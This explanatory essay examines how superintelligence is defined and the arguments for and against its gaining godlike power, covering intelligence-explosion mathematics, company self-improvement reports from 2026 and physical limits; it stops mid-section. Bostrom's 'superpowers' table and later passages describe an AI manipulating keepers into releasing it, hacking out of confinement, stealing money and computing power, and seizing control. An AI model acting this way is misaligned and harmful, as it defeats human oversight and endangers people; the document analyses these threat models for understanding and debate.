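# Superintelligence with godlike powers: what the idea assumes and why it is disputed

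## What is meant by a superintelligence with godlike powers

A superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) system that far outperforms humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Some writers, whether they hope for it or fear it, imagine a nearly godlike system that knows almost everything, can do almost anything, and has influence that reaches across time. Much of the disagreement over advanced AI is about how much of that picture to accept. The usual definitions of superintelligence only compare a machine's performance with that of people, so the claim that such a machine would have power over the world needs further argument.

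### Definitions since 1965

The idea goes back to a 1965 paper by the British mathematician I. J. Good. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever (quoted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*). Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good expected such a machine to design even better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion".

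The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the modern term its usual meaning in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program doesn't qualify, however well it plays, because it excels in only one domain. Bostrom distinguished three forms. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, only much faster. Bostrom estimated that a simulated brain running at ten thousand times normal speed would write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system. Bostrom's example is a planet with a million times the Earth's population. If one person in ten billion is as gifted as Newton or Einstein, about 700,000 such people would be alive there at once. A quality superintelligence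 is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. The closest comparison is the gap between humans and other animals.

The forms are good at different things. In *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 summary of Bostrom's chapter for an online reading group, Katja Grace gave the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person sped up tenfold finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side finish only a little sooner than one. Bostrom thinks the differences matter less in the long run, because any of the forms could develop the others. One reader doubted that adding more minds would help much, and reported that significant advances per scientist had fallen by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. Others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. Nobody in the exchange had data that could distinguish between the two explanations,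 so it is hard to know how much a million extra minds would help.

Later definitions differ in how capable an AI must be to qualify as superintelligent. A petition against superintelligence from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, refers to AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT, told CBS News that a cluster of AIs smarter than all eight billion people together "would certainly count".

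*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the most concrete definition. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that performs at the level of a median human on most cognitive tasks. (Other writers require more, for instance that an AGI can do any task that humans can.) Artificial superintelligence (ASI) has to exceed large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. As a rough guide, if tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts worked on a single problem for ten years, an ASI would reliably beat their result in perhaps a year or less.

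Genewein and colleagues limited the imagined experts to the technology of 2010, because otherwise the humans could pass the test by building a superintelligence and giving it the problem. They also considered, but did not adopt, a stricter definition, under which a system would be an ASI only if human help no longer improved its results. AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, do not qualify under the definition they adopted, because each is superhuman in only one domain.

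A machine could therefore meet Good's definition by surpassing every living person at every intellectual task and still fall short of DeepMind's. People who disagree about whether superintelligence is near may be using different definitions of it.

### Intelligence as an average over all tasks

All these definitions use humans as the standard of comparison. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both co-wrote the DeepMind report, had earlier proposed a measure that does not depend on comparison with humans, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They surveyed some 70 informal definitions of intelligence, as *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) recounts, and argued that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

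This can be turned into a number by adding up the reward an agent can expect to collect in every environment that a computer program could in principle reproduce. An agent is anything that receives information and acts on it. An environment, such as a maze, a card game or a market, responds to the agent's actions and gives it rewards that track how well it is meeting some goal.

Simple environments count for more in the total. Legg and Hutter measured the complexity of an environment by the length of the shortest program that describes it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Each extra bit of length halves the weight, so an environment whose program is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) informally describes the score as the sum of how well the agent performs in all computable environments, with the simpler ones counting more.

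One theoretical agent, AIXI, achieves the highest possible score by definition. It treats every computable world as a hypothesis about the world it is in, gives simpler hypotheses more credence at the start, revises those credences as it observes more, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No general procedure finds the shortest program for a given environment, so neither AIXI nor the score is computable, and no one can build AIXI. Programs that approximate it exist in theory and improve with more computing power, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power for each equal improvement.

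The measure therefore cannot be used to test a real system directly, but it is a way of thinking about the scale. The Legg-Hutter score rises by degrees, unlike the pass-or-fail Turing test, and AGI and superintelligence are regions on one continuum with AIXI at its end.

That end point still falls short of a god. AIXI is best on average, but Genewein and colleagues note that it does not collect the highest reward in every environment. The environment also limits what any agent can collect. If no sequence of actions leads to a goal, even the best possible agent cannot reach it. The report also acknowledges the criticism that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure of what a system can do in this one.

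### How the word "godlike" came in

The phrase "God-like AI" reached a wide public in April 2023 through Ian Hogarth's *Financial Times* essay, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. Hogarth (2023), an investor who had backed more than 50 AI start-ups, thought the abbreviation AGI failed to convey the enormity of the technology. He used "God-like AI" to mean a superintelligent computer that learns and develops autonomously, understands its environment without supervision, and can transform the world around it. He added that "we are not here yet" and that nobody could say exactly when we would be.

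When someone posted the essay on the forum LessWrong, commenters disagreed about the phrase. One objected that a sensational term would give critics an easy target. Another defended it as shorthand for properties that people have traditionally associated with gods, without any claim about an actual god.

Industry leaders have used similar language. The Christian Post's *What are tech moguls saying about AI, AGI and 'creating God'* reports Elon Musk's recollection that Google co-founder Larry Page once spoke of wanting to build a superintelligence, which Musk described as a "digital god". Broadband Breakfast's *AI Apocalypse* quotes OpenAI head Sam Altman on a "magic intelligence in the sky". It also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google and began to warn about the technology in 2023, as saying "It really is godlike". In November 2026, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote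 that superintelligence "is arriving" and warned of losing control to a system 1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

Other executives use the religious vocabulary to mock. The Independent's *How Silicon Valley is using religious language to talk about AI* quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complaining that people in the industry who talk about "one true AI" seem almost to think "they're creating God or something". Hogg (2024), in *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI*, reported that Arthur Mensch, who runs the French company Mistral, found the fascination with AI outsmarting humans "very religious". Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dismissed the idea of a "god AI" in January 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang claims that 'god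 AI' is a myth*, Huang meant a system with supreme command of human language, genomes, molecules, proteins and physics, and saw no researcher with any reasonable ability to create one.

Most of these people sell AI or invest in it, so their remarks are poor evidence about what AI will be able to do. They also mean different things. Hogarth meant autonomy and world-changing effects, Huang meant mastery of the sciences, and Wang meant a multiple of human ability that nobody knows how to measure.

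### Six powers

To judge the picture it helps to ask what a godlike system would be able to do. It would need some or all of six powers:

- Observing: it would take in what people everywhere are doing, and make sense of it.
- Predicting: it would work out from what it observes how events will go, including what particular people will choose.
- Persuading: it would bring people to believe or do what suits its purposes, even people who are on their guard.
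- Inventing: it would produce new science and technology at will, with few experiments or none.
- Acting on the past: it would influence people who lived before it existed. The best-known case is Roko's basilisk, a 2010 thought experiment in which a future AI punishes people who knew of it and did not help to create it.
- Holding the future: it would become a singleton, a single decision-making power at the top of the world with no effective rival, and would keep its goals in force for a very long time, a state known as lock-in.

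Some of these powers depend on others. Prediction requires observations, and most of the other powers would be useful for keeping control of the future. Acting on the past differs from the rest because those who take it seriously think the system would influence earlier people through what they expect it to do, without any signal travelling backwards in time.

A system can also have one power, or a small part of one, without the others. Hogarth recalled that after losing in 2017 to a DeepMind program that could only play Go, the champion Ke Jie said it had become "like a god of Go".

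### Possible, sufficient, soon

Someone who says that a superintelligence would have one of these powers may mean that physics allows it, that intelligence alone would be enough to gain it, or that it will come soon. People often treat these as a single claim, though the evidence for each is different.

Genewein and colleagues write that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". No signal can travel faster than light, computation uses energy, measurements have finite precision, and there are questions that no program can answer. These limits still leave open a great deal that an ASI could do, and Genewein and colleagues concede that such general limits rarely settle concrete cases, such as whether it could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain.

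Ageing illustrates the gap between what physics allows and what intelligence alone would achieve. No known law of nature forbids a cure, but a system that had designed one would still have to test it. Where no simulation of a living organism is precise enough, the test would have to use real organisms and could go no faster than their biology allows. Making and distributing the treatment would take materials, energy and regulatory approval. A more intelligent designer would need fewer attempts, but how many fewer depends on biology as much as on intelligence. Hogarth includes the ability to transform the world in the definition of God-like AI, without arguing that intelligence would produce that ability.

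Forecasters also disagree about when superintelligence will arrive. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects it within one to ten years, while Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told CBS News in September 2026 that AI would need years, if not decades, to match human skills comprehensively. The case for an early date rests partly on growth in "effective compute", a measure that combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms. Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly gains of about 1.5, 2.5 and 3 times to get roughly a tenfold increase each year, but they do not know whether ability will keep pace. All these forecasts concern machines that outperform people at cognitive tasks, so even a correct date would not show whether such a machine could, say, foresee an election.

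Some hopes for AI depend on all three claims being true. In a passage quoted by The Independent, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes about defeating most diseases over five to ten years, though he begins with an "if". For diseases to be defeated this way, the cures must be physically possible, AI must be able to find them and get them through testing, and it must do so within the decade.

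In December 2026 AI is far ahead of people at some intellectual work. In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that was one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Common Dreams reported that month that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced a proof found with the company's model Claude. In October AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard certain computing problems are, with a machine-checked proof, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recounted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Genewein and colleagues list an AI-built proof that the equations of fluid flow, with an outside force applied, can break down in finite time. Their other examples include agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks largely on their own. One agent project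 moved a program of 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and another found and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. Nobody has yet built a superintelligence by any of the definitions above, and no existing system can watch everyone, foresee events in detail, persuade anyone, invent at will, reach into the past or control the future.

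## How people argue from intelligence to vast power

People who expect a superintelligence to gain vast power usually rely on one or more of five arguments. Some support only the claim that machines could far outdo people at thinking, while others support the further claim that such a machine would end up in control of the world.

### Room above the human level

Headroom is the room for performance above the human level on a given task. An argument from headroom to power can run like this:

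- Evolution built the human brain under limits that machines escape. The brain has to fit through a birth canal, run on about 20 watts, and use neurons that fire a few hundred times a second at most.
- It would be a coincidence if a brain built that way were close to the best possible one.
- Modest differences between brains can have enormous effects. A chimpanzee's brain resembles a human's and is about a third of the size, yet humans decide whether chimpanzees survive.
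- Machines could therefore exceed people by as much as people exceed chimpanzees, and would dominate people in the same way.

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that humans are probably close to the least intelligent species that could have built a technological civilization, because they built one almost as soon as they were able to, in evolutionary terms.

The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence has objected that the world is too unpredictable for extra intelligence to help beyond a certain point. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), Sotala accepted that prediction has limits but saw no reason to think people are near them, since some amateur forecasters had already outdone professional intelligence analysts.

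Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, also guesses that there is a lot of headroom, but she points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that it varies from task to task. No machine can do better at tic-tac-toe than a careful person. Forks are already about 95% as good as a fork can be, so even a brilliant designer could improve them only a little. There is more room where people use clumsy methods, as in mental arithmetic, and where thinking is the slowest part of the job. In contests, the gains may cancel out. If both sides in a trial had superhuman lawyers, the verdicts might be much the same as before.

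The comparison with chimpanzees is weaker than it looks. Grace argues that people are powerful largely because they share their discoveries and accumulate them over generations. The important difference between human and chimpanzee brains may be whatever lets people do this. AI systems that learn from human writing already have much of the benefit, so making them more intelligent would not necessarily produce another jump in power as large as the one from chimpanzees to humans.

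The headroom argument makes it likely that machines can far exceed people at many tasks, as chess programs did at chess decades ago. But the argument doesn't show how far machines could exceed people at the tasks that bring power, such as winning allies or running a war.

### Speed, copies and shared memory

A machine only as clever as a good researcher could still get a great deal done if it worked faster than a person and if many copies of it ran at once and shared what they learned. This argument assumes that a program can do the researcher's work, that there is enough computing power for the copies, and that the work divides well among them.

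Suppose, for illustration, that a company runs 100,000 copies of such a program at 20 times human speed. A person works about 2,000 hours a year, while a program can work all 8,760, about 4.4 times as many. Each year the company gets 100,000 × 20 × 4.4, or nearly nine million, researcher-years of work. A problem that would take one person ten years of full-time work (20,000 hours) takes a single copy 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. When one copy learns a technique, the company can pass it to all the others by updating the program or a shared set of notes, whereas every new human researcher needs years of education.

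The computing power for this may well exist soon. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, then in ten years companies could run ten billion instances of today's AI for each one they can run now. They expect the computing cost of a fixed job to fall at least fourfold a year even if spending on hardware stopped growing. At a fourfold rate, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They add that more advanced systems may need much more computing power each, so the number of copies could be far lower.

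Nine million researcher-years of work produce less than nine million times one researcher's yearly progress, because people who work on a problem at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. The economist Charles Jones allows for this by raising the number of researchers to a power, λ, that is at most 1. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make only ten times as much progress. Copies of one program may duplicate more work than a group of people would, because they are likely to have the same blind spots. Adding more copies also can't speed up a slow experiment.

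A program as good as a researcher would supply an enormous amount of intellectual labour, which would belong, at least at first, to whoever controlled the computers.

### The chess argument

Someone who plays chess badly can still predict that Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, will beat the world champion. The same person cannot predict Stockfish's moves, since anyone who could do that would play as well as Stockfish. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, use this example in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to argue that people would lose a conflict with a superintelligence. The argument has three premises:

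- Past results reveal how strong a player is, even to someone who cannot follow the moves.
- If one player is much stronger, that player almost always wins.
- A conflict between people and a superintelligence would be like a game in which the superintelligence is much the stronger player.

Chess ratings make the first two premises precise. The philosopher Toby Ord explains in his paper *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that the Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, and that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. On the usual scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and a lead of 800 means a hundred to one.

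The chess analogy is a good answer to people who refuse to worry until somebody explains, step by step, how an AI would win, but it is much more doubtful as a model of a real conflict. Chess players start with equal pieces and know all the rules, while an AI would start without property or legal rights, on hardware that people can switch off. Ord notes that even a perfect reasoner can lose an unbalanced game.

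Supporters reply that the real world offers far more possible moves than a chessboard, and that people cannot guard against moves they have never thought of. They add that an AI could delay open conflict until it had gathered enough resources. Both replies are reasonable, but there is no measure of skill in struggles over power like the Elo rating in chess, so nobody knows how large a lead in intelligence would make up for a poor starting position.

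### Bostrom's "cognitive superpowers"

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is more specific about how such a system might win. Bostrom identifies six strategically important tasks and says that a system has the corresponding "superpower" if it excels enough at one of them.

| Task | What an AI with this superpower could do |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Make itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | Reach distant goals and overcome intelligent opponents |
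| Social manipulation | Recruit human helpers, or talk its keepers into releasing it |
| Hacking | Steal money and computing power, or escape from a closed system |
| Technology research | Create weapons or surveillance systems |
| Economic productivity | Earn money to buy influence and hardware |

According to this argument, each of the six tasks turns thinking into some resource, and an AI could use one resource to get another. A system far ahead at all six could therefore gain control of most things people now control. An AI wouldn't need all six superpowers at the start, because with intelligence amplification alone it could improve itself until it had the rest.

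The table shows that an AI confined to a computer has several routes to money, helpers and machines. But calling an ability a "superpower" already assumes most of what is in dispute. An AI that hacks better than any person has no hacking superpower if its targets use equally good AI to defend themselves. Bostrom acknowledges that an agent's power depends on its abilities relative to those of other agents with conflicting goals.

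Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training AI to succeed at tasks favours systems that pursue goals effectively. In their view, companies cannot reliably choose those goals, because a model's behaviour comes from billions or trillions of numbers that nobody knows how to read. They expect that a system generally more competent than people would beat them, as Stockfish does at chess, and would take resources they need to survive. Their conclusion about power doesn't require any particular superpower, but it depends on the chess argument and on the claim that competence at tasks in training carries over to a conflict with people.

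Reviewers were divided over the book. Adam Becker wrote in *The Atlantic* that Yudkowsky and Soares fail to make an evidence-based scientific case. The two can reply that direct evidence of a superintelligence defeating humanity would come too late to help. That is a good reason to take indirect evidence seriously, but it doesn't make that evidence stronger.

### Self-improvement

I. J. Good predicted an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and capability rises very fast. This requires a machine that can design a better one, but each round must also bring enough improvement to keep the process going, and the rounds must be short.

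Both have long been disputed. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists diminishing returns, a possible upper bound on intelligence and the difficulty of devising better learning algorithms among the standard objections. The computer scientist Toby Walsh accepted that AI might become superhuman but doubted that runaway growth would follow. In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), Yampolskiy examined Walsh's six arguments and agreed that the outcome was uncertain, but leaned towards runaway growth.

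#### The growth equation

Economists and computer scientists often model the loop with one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is some measure of the AI's capability, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, and k is a constant that sets the overall speed. The exponent r determines how strongly capability affects the rate of progress. If r is 1, doubling capability doubles the rate. The table shows how capability grows from A = 1 when k = 0.5 per year.

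| r | How A grows | A after 1 year | A after 1.9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | In a straight line | 1.50 | 1.95 |
| 0.5 | With the square of time | 1.56 | 2.18 |
| 1 | Exponentially | 1.65 | 2.59 |
| 2 | To infinity at 2 years | 2.00 | 20 |

A grows more slowly than an exponential when r is below 1, and more slowly than a straight line when r is negative. When r is above 1, A passes every finite level before a definite date, where the curve has a vertical asymptote. Mathematicians call this a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The equation may still describe a long stretch of the rise before something stops it.

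The value of r depends on how much AI adds to research labour and how much harder new ideas become to find. In Jones's model of technological progress, the rate of progress is proportional to L^λ × A^(1−β), where L is the number of researchers and β measures how much harder ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on A is below 1, so growth is slower than exponential. But if AI does the research, more efficient AI also means more researchers, because the same computers can run more copies. L then rises in proportion to A, and r becomes 1 + λ − β. There is a singularity if λ is larger than β, meaning the extra labour outweighs the growing difficulty.

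Ord points out that A in this version measures software efficiency. The model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, which may or may not come with an explosion in intelligence.

#### Faster than exponential, without an asymptote

In this equation, any growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord (2026) shows that this result comes from making the rate of progress a power of A, and need not hold for other functions. If the rate is some other function f(A), the time to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A), which adds up the time needed for each small gain. There is a singularity only if that total is finite.

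If f(A) = A log A, the logarithm of A grows exponentially, so A grows as an exponential of an exponential. Starting from 10, in suitable units of time, A is about 500 at time 1, 25 million at time 2 and 10^20 at time 3. A eventually exceeds any exponential but is finite at every date. Ord thinks this could happen if progress depends on the number of AI researchers multiplied by a small benefit that each gets from working among the others. Ray Kurzweil, the writer most closely associated with the word "singularity", preferred this equation because he could not see how a finite world would yield infinite knowledge. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) also distinguishes growth that becomes infinite at a definite date from very fast growth that never does.

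#### Generation time

Ord's more important result comes from treating the loop as a series of steps. An AI has to finish building its successor before the successor can contribute. The time one turn of the loop takes is called the generation time.

Suppose each generation takes six months and squares A. If A starts at 10, it reaches 100 after six months, 10,000 after a year and 100 million after eighteen months. This is much faster than exponential growth, but A is still finite at any given date, because only a finite number of generations fit before then and each adds a finite amount. However large the improvements are, there can be no singularity if the generation time is fixed, or if it shrinks but never drops below some minimum.

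A singularity requires infinitely many generations in a finite time, so the time per generation has to approach zero quickly enough to keep the total finite. Ray Solomonoff gave a simple example in 1985. Suppose AIs working as researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

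Ord proves that there is a singularity exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total and A grows without limit. The size of each improvement hardly matters. If the nth generation takes 1/n of a year, the times add up to infinity, so there is no singularity even if every generation multiplies A by 2^A. If it takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, the total is finite, and adding only 1/n to A each time still produces a singularity.

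In practice, generations probably can't become arbitrarily short. Ord estimates that designing a better way to train a model takes months, and designing a successor to today's chip-making machines takes decades. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but those changes alone would soon stop producing improvements. Ord therefore thinks a likely course is exponential growth at the pace of human research, then accelerating growth as AI takes over the work, then exponential growth at a much higher rate, and finally a plateau. Physical limits might cause the plateau, or a shortage of training data or the limits of current methods might cause it well before then.

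Ord's result removes the strongest mathematical reason for expecting unlimited capability by a certain date, but it is much less reassuring about safety. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would still bring a decade's worth of progress.

It also matters what A measures. The research group METR, for example, measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete. That length could in principle go to infinity, but this would only mean that AI did tasks of that kind with perfect reliability. Unlimited computing power might likewise leave AI weak in fields where nobody has a clear way to score its answers. Even if one of these measures reached infinity, that would not give a system mastery of everything.

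#### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that sustained, accelerating self-improvement is a strong claim and that its supporters have not given strong enough evidence for it. One of his reasons is that ideas get harder to find. Maintaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Another reason is that if AI speeds up most parts of research but not all of them, the slow parts become bottlenecks that limit overall progress. Thorstad also argues that intelligence has tended to grow more slowly than the resources behind it. Computing power has grown exponentially for decades, while performance in chess and some other fields has improved roughly linearly.

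Supporters can fairly reply that chess's Elo scale is logarithmic, so, as Ord notes, steady gains in Elo are exponential gains in the odds of winning. Whether chess supports Thorstad's argument depends on whether progress is measured in Elo or in odds, and there is no agreement on which to use.

The evidence about ideas is harder to dismiss. Supporters reply that AI would increase the number of researchers far faster than human population growth ever has. Thorstad's evidence shows that β in the equation is well above zero, but an explosion requires only that λ be larger. Bottlenecks are a separate problem, because the equation treats research as a single activity that labour alone can speed up. Thorstad's case doesn't rule out an explosion, but it means that those who predict one must show that labour is the limiting factor.

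#### What AI companies reported in 2026

Some evidence on this comes from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report on the company's new model. It found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved.

The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026) that AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed human work. Agents handled 11.9% of changes entirely by themselves in September, up from 7.5% in April. The company's index of progress, built from 92 tests, had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, about 30% faster than the earlier rate of 0.091, but the difference was not statistically significant. The Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to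 more investment and computing power. The assessment drew on a survey of only 12 senior staff, so it could easily have missed a modest speed-up.

Six weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, sounded more enthusiastic. In an interview with the *Financial Times* at the end of November, he said recursive self-improvement had sped up development and produced better models, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). He also credited investments made six or seven months earlier and gave no details of how Google uses recursive self-improvement, according to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*. His remark may reflect real change since the report, but he gave no numbers and had a product to promote.

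By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing over 80% of the code that the company merged, according to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* (2026). Engineers were merging about eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and the typical respondent in a survey of 130 employees estimated a fourfold increase in output. Anthropic thought these numbers probably overstated the gain.

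AI can speed up coding a lot while speeding up the whole project only a little. If writing code takes up 40% of a project and AI makes it instantaneous, the other 60% still takes as long as before, and the project finishes only about 1.7 times as fast. The overall speedup therefore depends largely on whether AI can also do the rest of the work, including choosing which experiments to run.

Anthropic has tried this on one open-ended research project, giving a group of Claude agents an unsolved problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had made modest progress on it in about a week. Business Standard reports that the agents came close to solving it after more than 800 hours of combined running time. Google's report still lists designing experiments among the mainly human jobs, so this result is some evidence that the bottleneck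 may not last. But people set the problem, and running a laboratory involves much more than a single project.

None of these figures can show whether an explosion has begun. Faster research may only mean a larger k in the growth equation, whereas an explosion depends on how the returns and the generation time change over many rounds. Ord recommends that governments consider requiring companies to report their generation times, which would be more informative than the share of code that AI writes.

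### Does intelligence bring power?

Suppose AI does come to far exceed people at thinking. The critics' remaining objections concern what it could do with the advantage.

#### Society and other advantages

Grace compares a genius in the Stone Age, who might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, with an average American, who can order drinks from across the world. The American's power comes from the work of millions of other people. Someone twice as clever as anyone else gets a larger share of the technology that everyone uses, not technology that is twice as good. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann.

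Supporters can answer that an AI need not work alone, since a hundred thousand copies could do the work of a hundred thousand people. Grace largely grants this. She guesses that AI will be better than people at absorbing human knowledge and at coordinating, and she accepts that enough systems together could make great progress. She thinks whether AI could take over the world depends on how much intellectual labour it supplies in total and how much of that goes towards gaining power. In her view, AI systems whose combined ability slightly exceeded von Neumann's couldn't do it, but systems that together matched a million modern civilizations probably could.

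Grace also doubts that intelligence reliably beats other advantages, such as money, allies and a reputation for honesty. Elephants, for example, don't rule over gnats, and people with an IQ of 130 seem to earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. One reply is that people are too alike for us to learn much from comparing them. Grace responds that in chess, the best and worst human players are about 2,000 Elo points apart, and AI research took from the 1950s to 1997 to get from amateur level to world champion. This shows that the human range is wide in one game, but not what would happen far outside that range, which is the case that matters for superintelligence.

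An AI's power would also depend on its position in society. Its owners would normally collect the money it earned, and people could refuse it legal rights or decline to trust it. People would also have AI tools of their own. Grace writes that an AI agent that made art would have seemed astonishingly fast in 2015, but hardly faster than an artist using the software of late 2022. Supporters reply that a capable system might steal what it could not own, and that competing companies would give their systems more and more authority because doing so would be profitable.

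Grace's most general objection is that the same reasoning seems to apply to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from humanity's, can do things no individual can, and seek power, but few people expect them to wipe out the human race. One reply is that corporations consist of people, who think at human speed and can refuse orders. Grace responds that the argument for AI catastrophe should then include these differences as premises. The case from speed and copying is stronger because it includes some of them. She concludes that the risk is a reasonable concern, but she doesn't see why anyone would think catastrophe overwhelmingly likely.

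#### Pinker and Kelly

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. He defines intelligence as the ability to find means to a goal, whatever that goal is. He also rejects the idea that intelligence alone can solve any problem, because knowledge comes from testing explanations against the world.

Bostrom and others reply that an AI could seek power without any desire to dominate, because money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal. Their argument also requires only that the AI have an advantage over people, which is much less than the power to solve every problem. The point about goals is sound, but it leaves out how hard it is to gain power. Grace observes that controlling the universe would help with nearly all human goals, including finding romance, and that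 hardly anyone tries it because it is so difficult. An AI would have a reason to seize power only if doing so were easy enough compared with other ways of reaching its goals.

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, argued against the idea of a single scale of intelligence in the essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017). Minds have many separate abilities, and a squirrel outdoes people at one of them, remembering where it buried thousands of acorns. Kelly also uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that thinking alone can solve problems that in fact need slow experiments.

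Supporters don't need to assume that intelligence can be measured on a single scale. An AI that was better than people at planning, persuasion, engineering and war would be dangerous even if it was worse at other things, and definitions such as DeepMind's require superiority at virtually all tasks. Kelly's objection does count against vague claims about a machine "a thousand times smarter" than a person. The complaint about thinkism is harder to answer in general, because some fields depend on experiments much more than others.

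#### Narayanan and Kapoor on capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) on the distinction between capability and power. They define power as the ability to change one's environment. People today have far more of it than people did thousands of years ago, although their brains are much the same, because they have better tools and institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool. A system's capability depends on how its developers build it, but its power also depends on what people connect it to and allow it to do. They therefore emphasise limiting access, auditing systems and keeping people in control more than preventing AI from becoming capable. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, slowly enough for institutions to adapt.

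Supporters of the arguments above accept the distinction but doubt that it offers much protection. A system that hacks, persuades or earns well enough can get access that nobody meant to give it. People may also hand over access willingly, since a company that checks every decision will lose business to one that doesn't. In *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, Mathur (2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu said Google would keep human oversight of self-improvement because of the danger of losing control. How long competing companies will keep such promises depends on laws and incentives as well as on the systems' capabilities.

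## What physics, chaos and computation rule out

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at a single instant. If it could also analyse all this data, Laplace wrote, "nothing would be uncertain" for it, and it would see the future as plainly as the past. He thought the human mind would always remain infinitely far below it. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, give this picture as one reason people assume that a superintelligence would have practically unlimited power. If the world is that predictable, a clever enough machine could exploit that predictability in any field.

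To predict the future as Laplace described, a machine would need exact measurements of the present, correct laws of nature, and enough computing power to work out the consequences before they happened. Physics, chaos theory and the theory of computation each rule out some of this for any mind, however intelligent. It is much less clear how far these limits would hamper a machine that only had to outdo people.

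### Light, energy and memory

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres a second. A message needs at least 0.07 seconds to reach the far side of the Earth, between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, and 4.2 years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun. This limit alone rules out Laplace's intelligence if it has to be inside the universe it predicts. An event one light-hour away can affect the Earth an hour later, and no warning of it can arrive sooner.

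Distance also slows down large machines. A processor that runs at 3 billion steps a second finishes each step in the time light takes to travel 10 centimetres. If a computer were spread over the whole planet, a signal from one side would take about 200 million steps to reach the other, even at the speed of light.

Computation also uses energy. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat:

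E = kT ln 2

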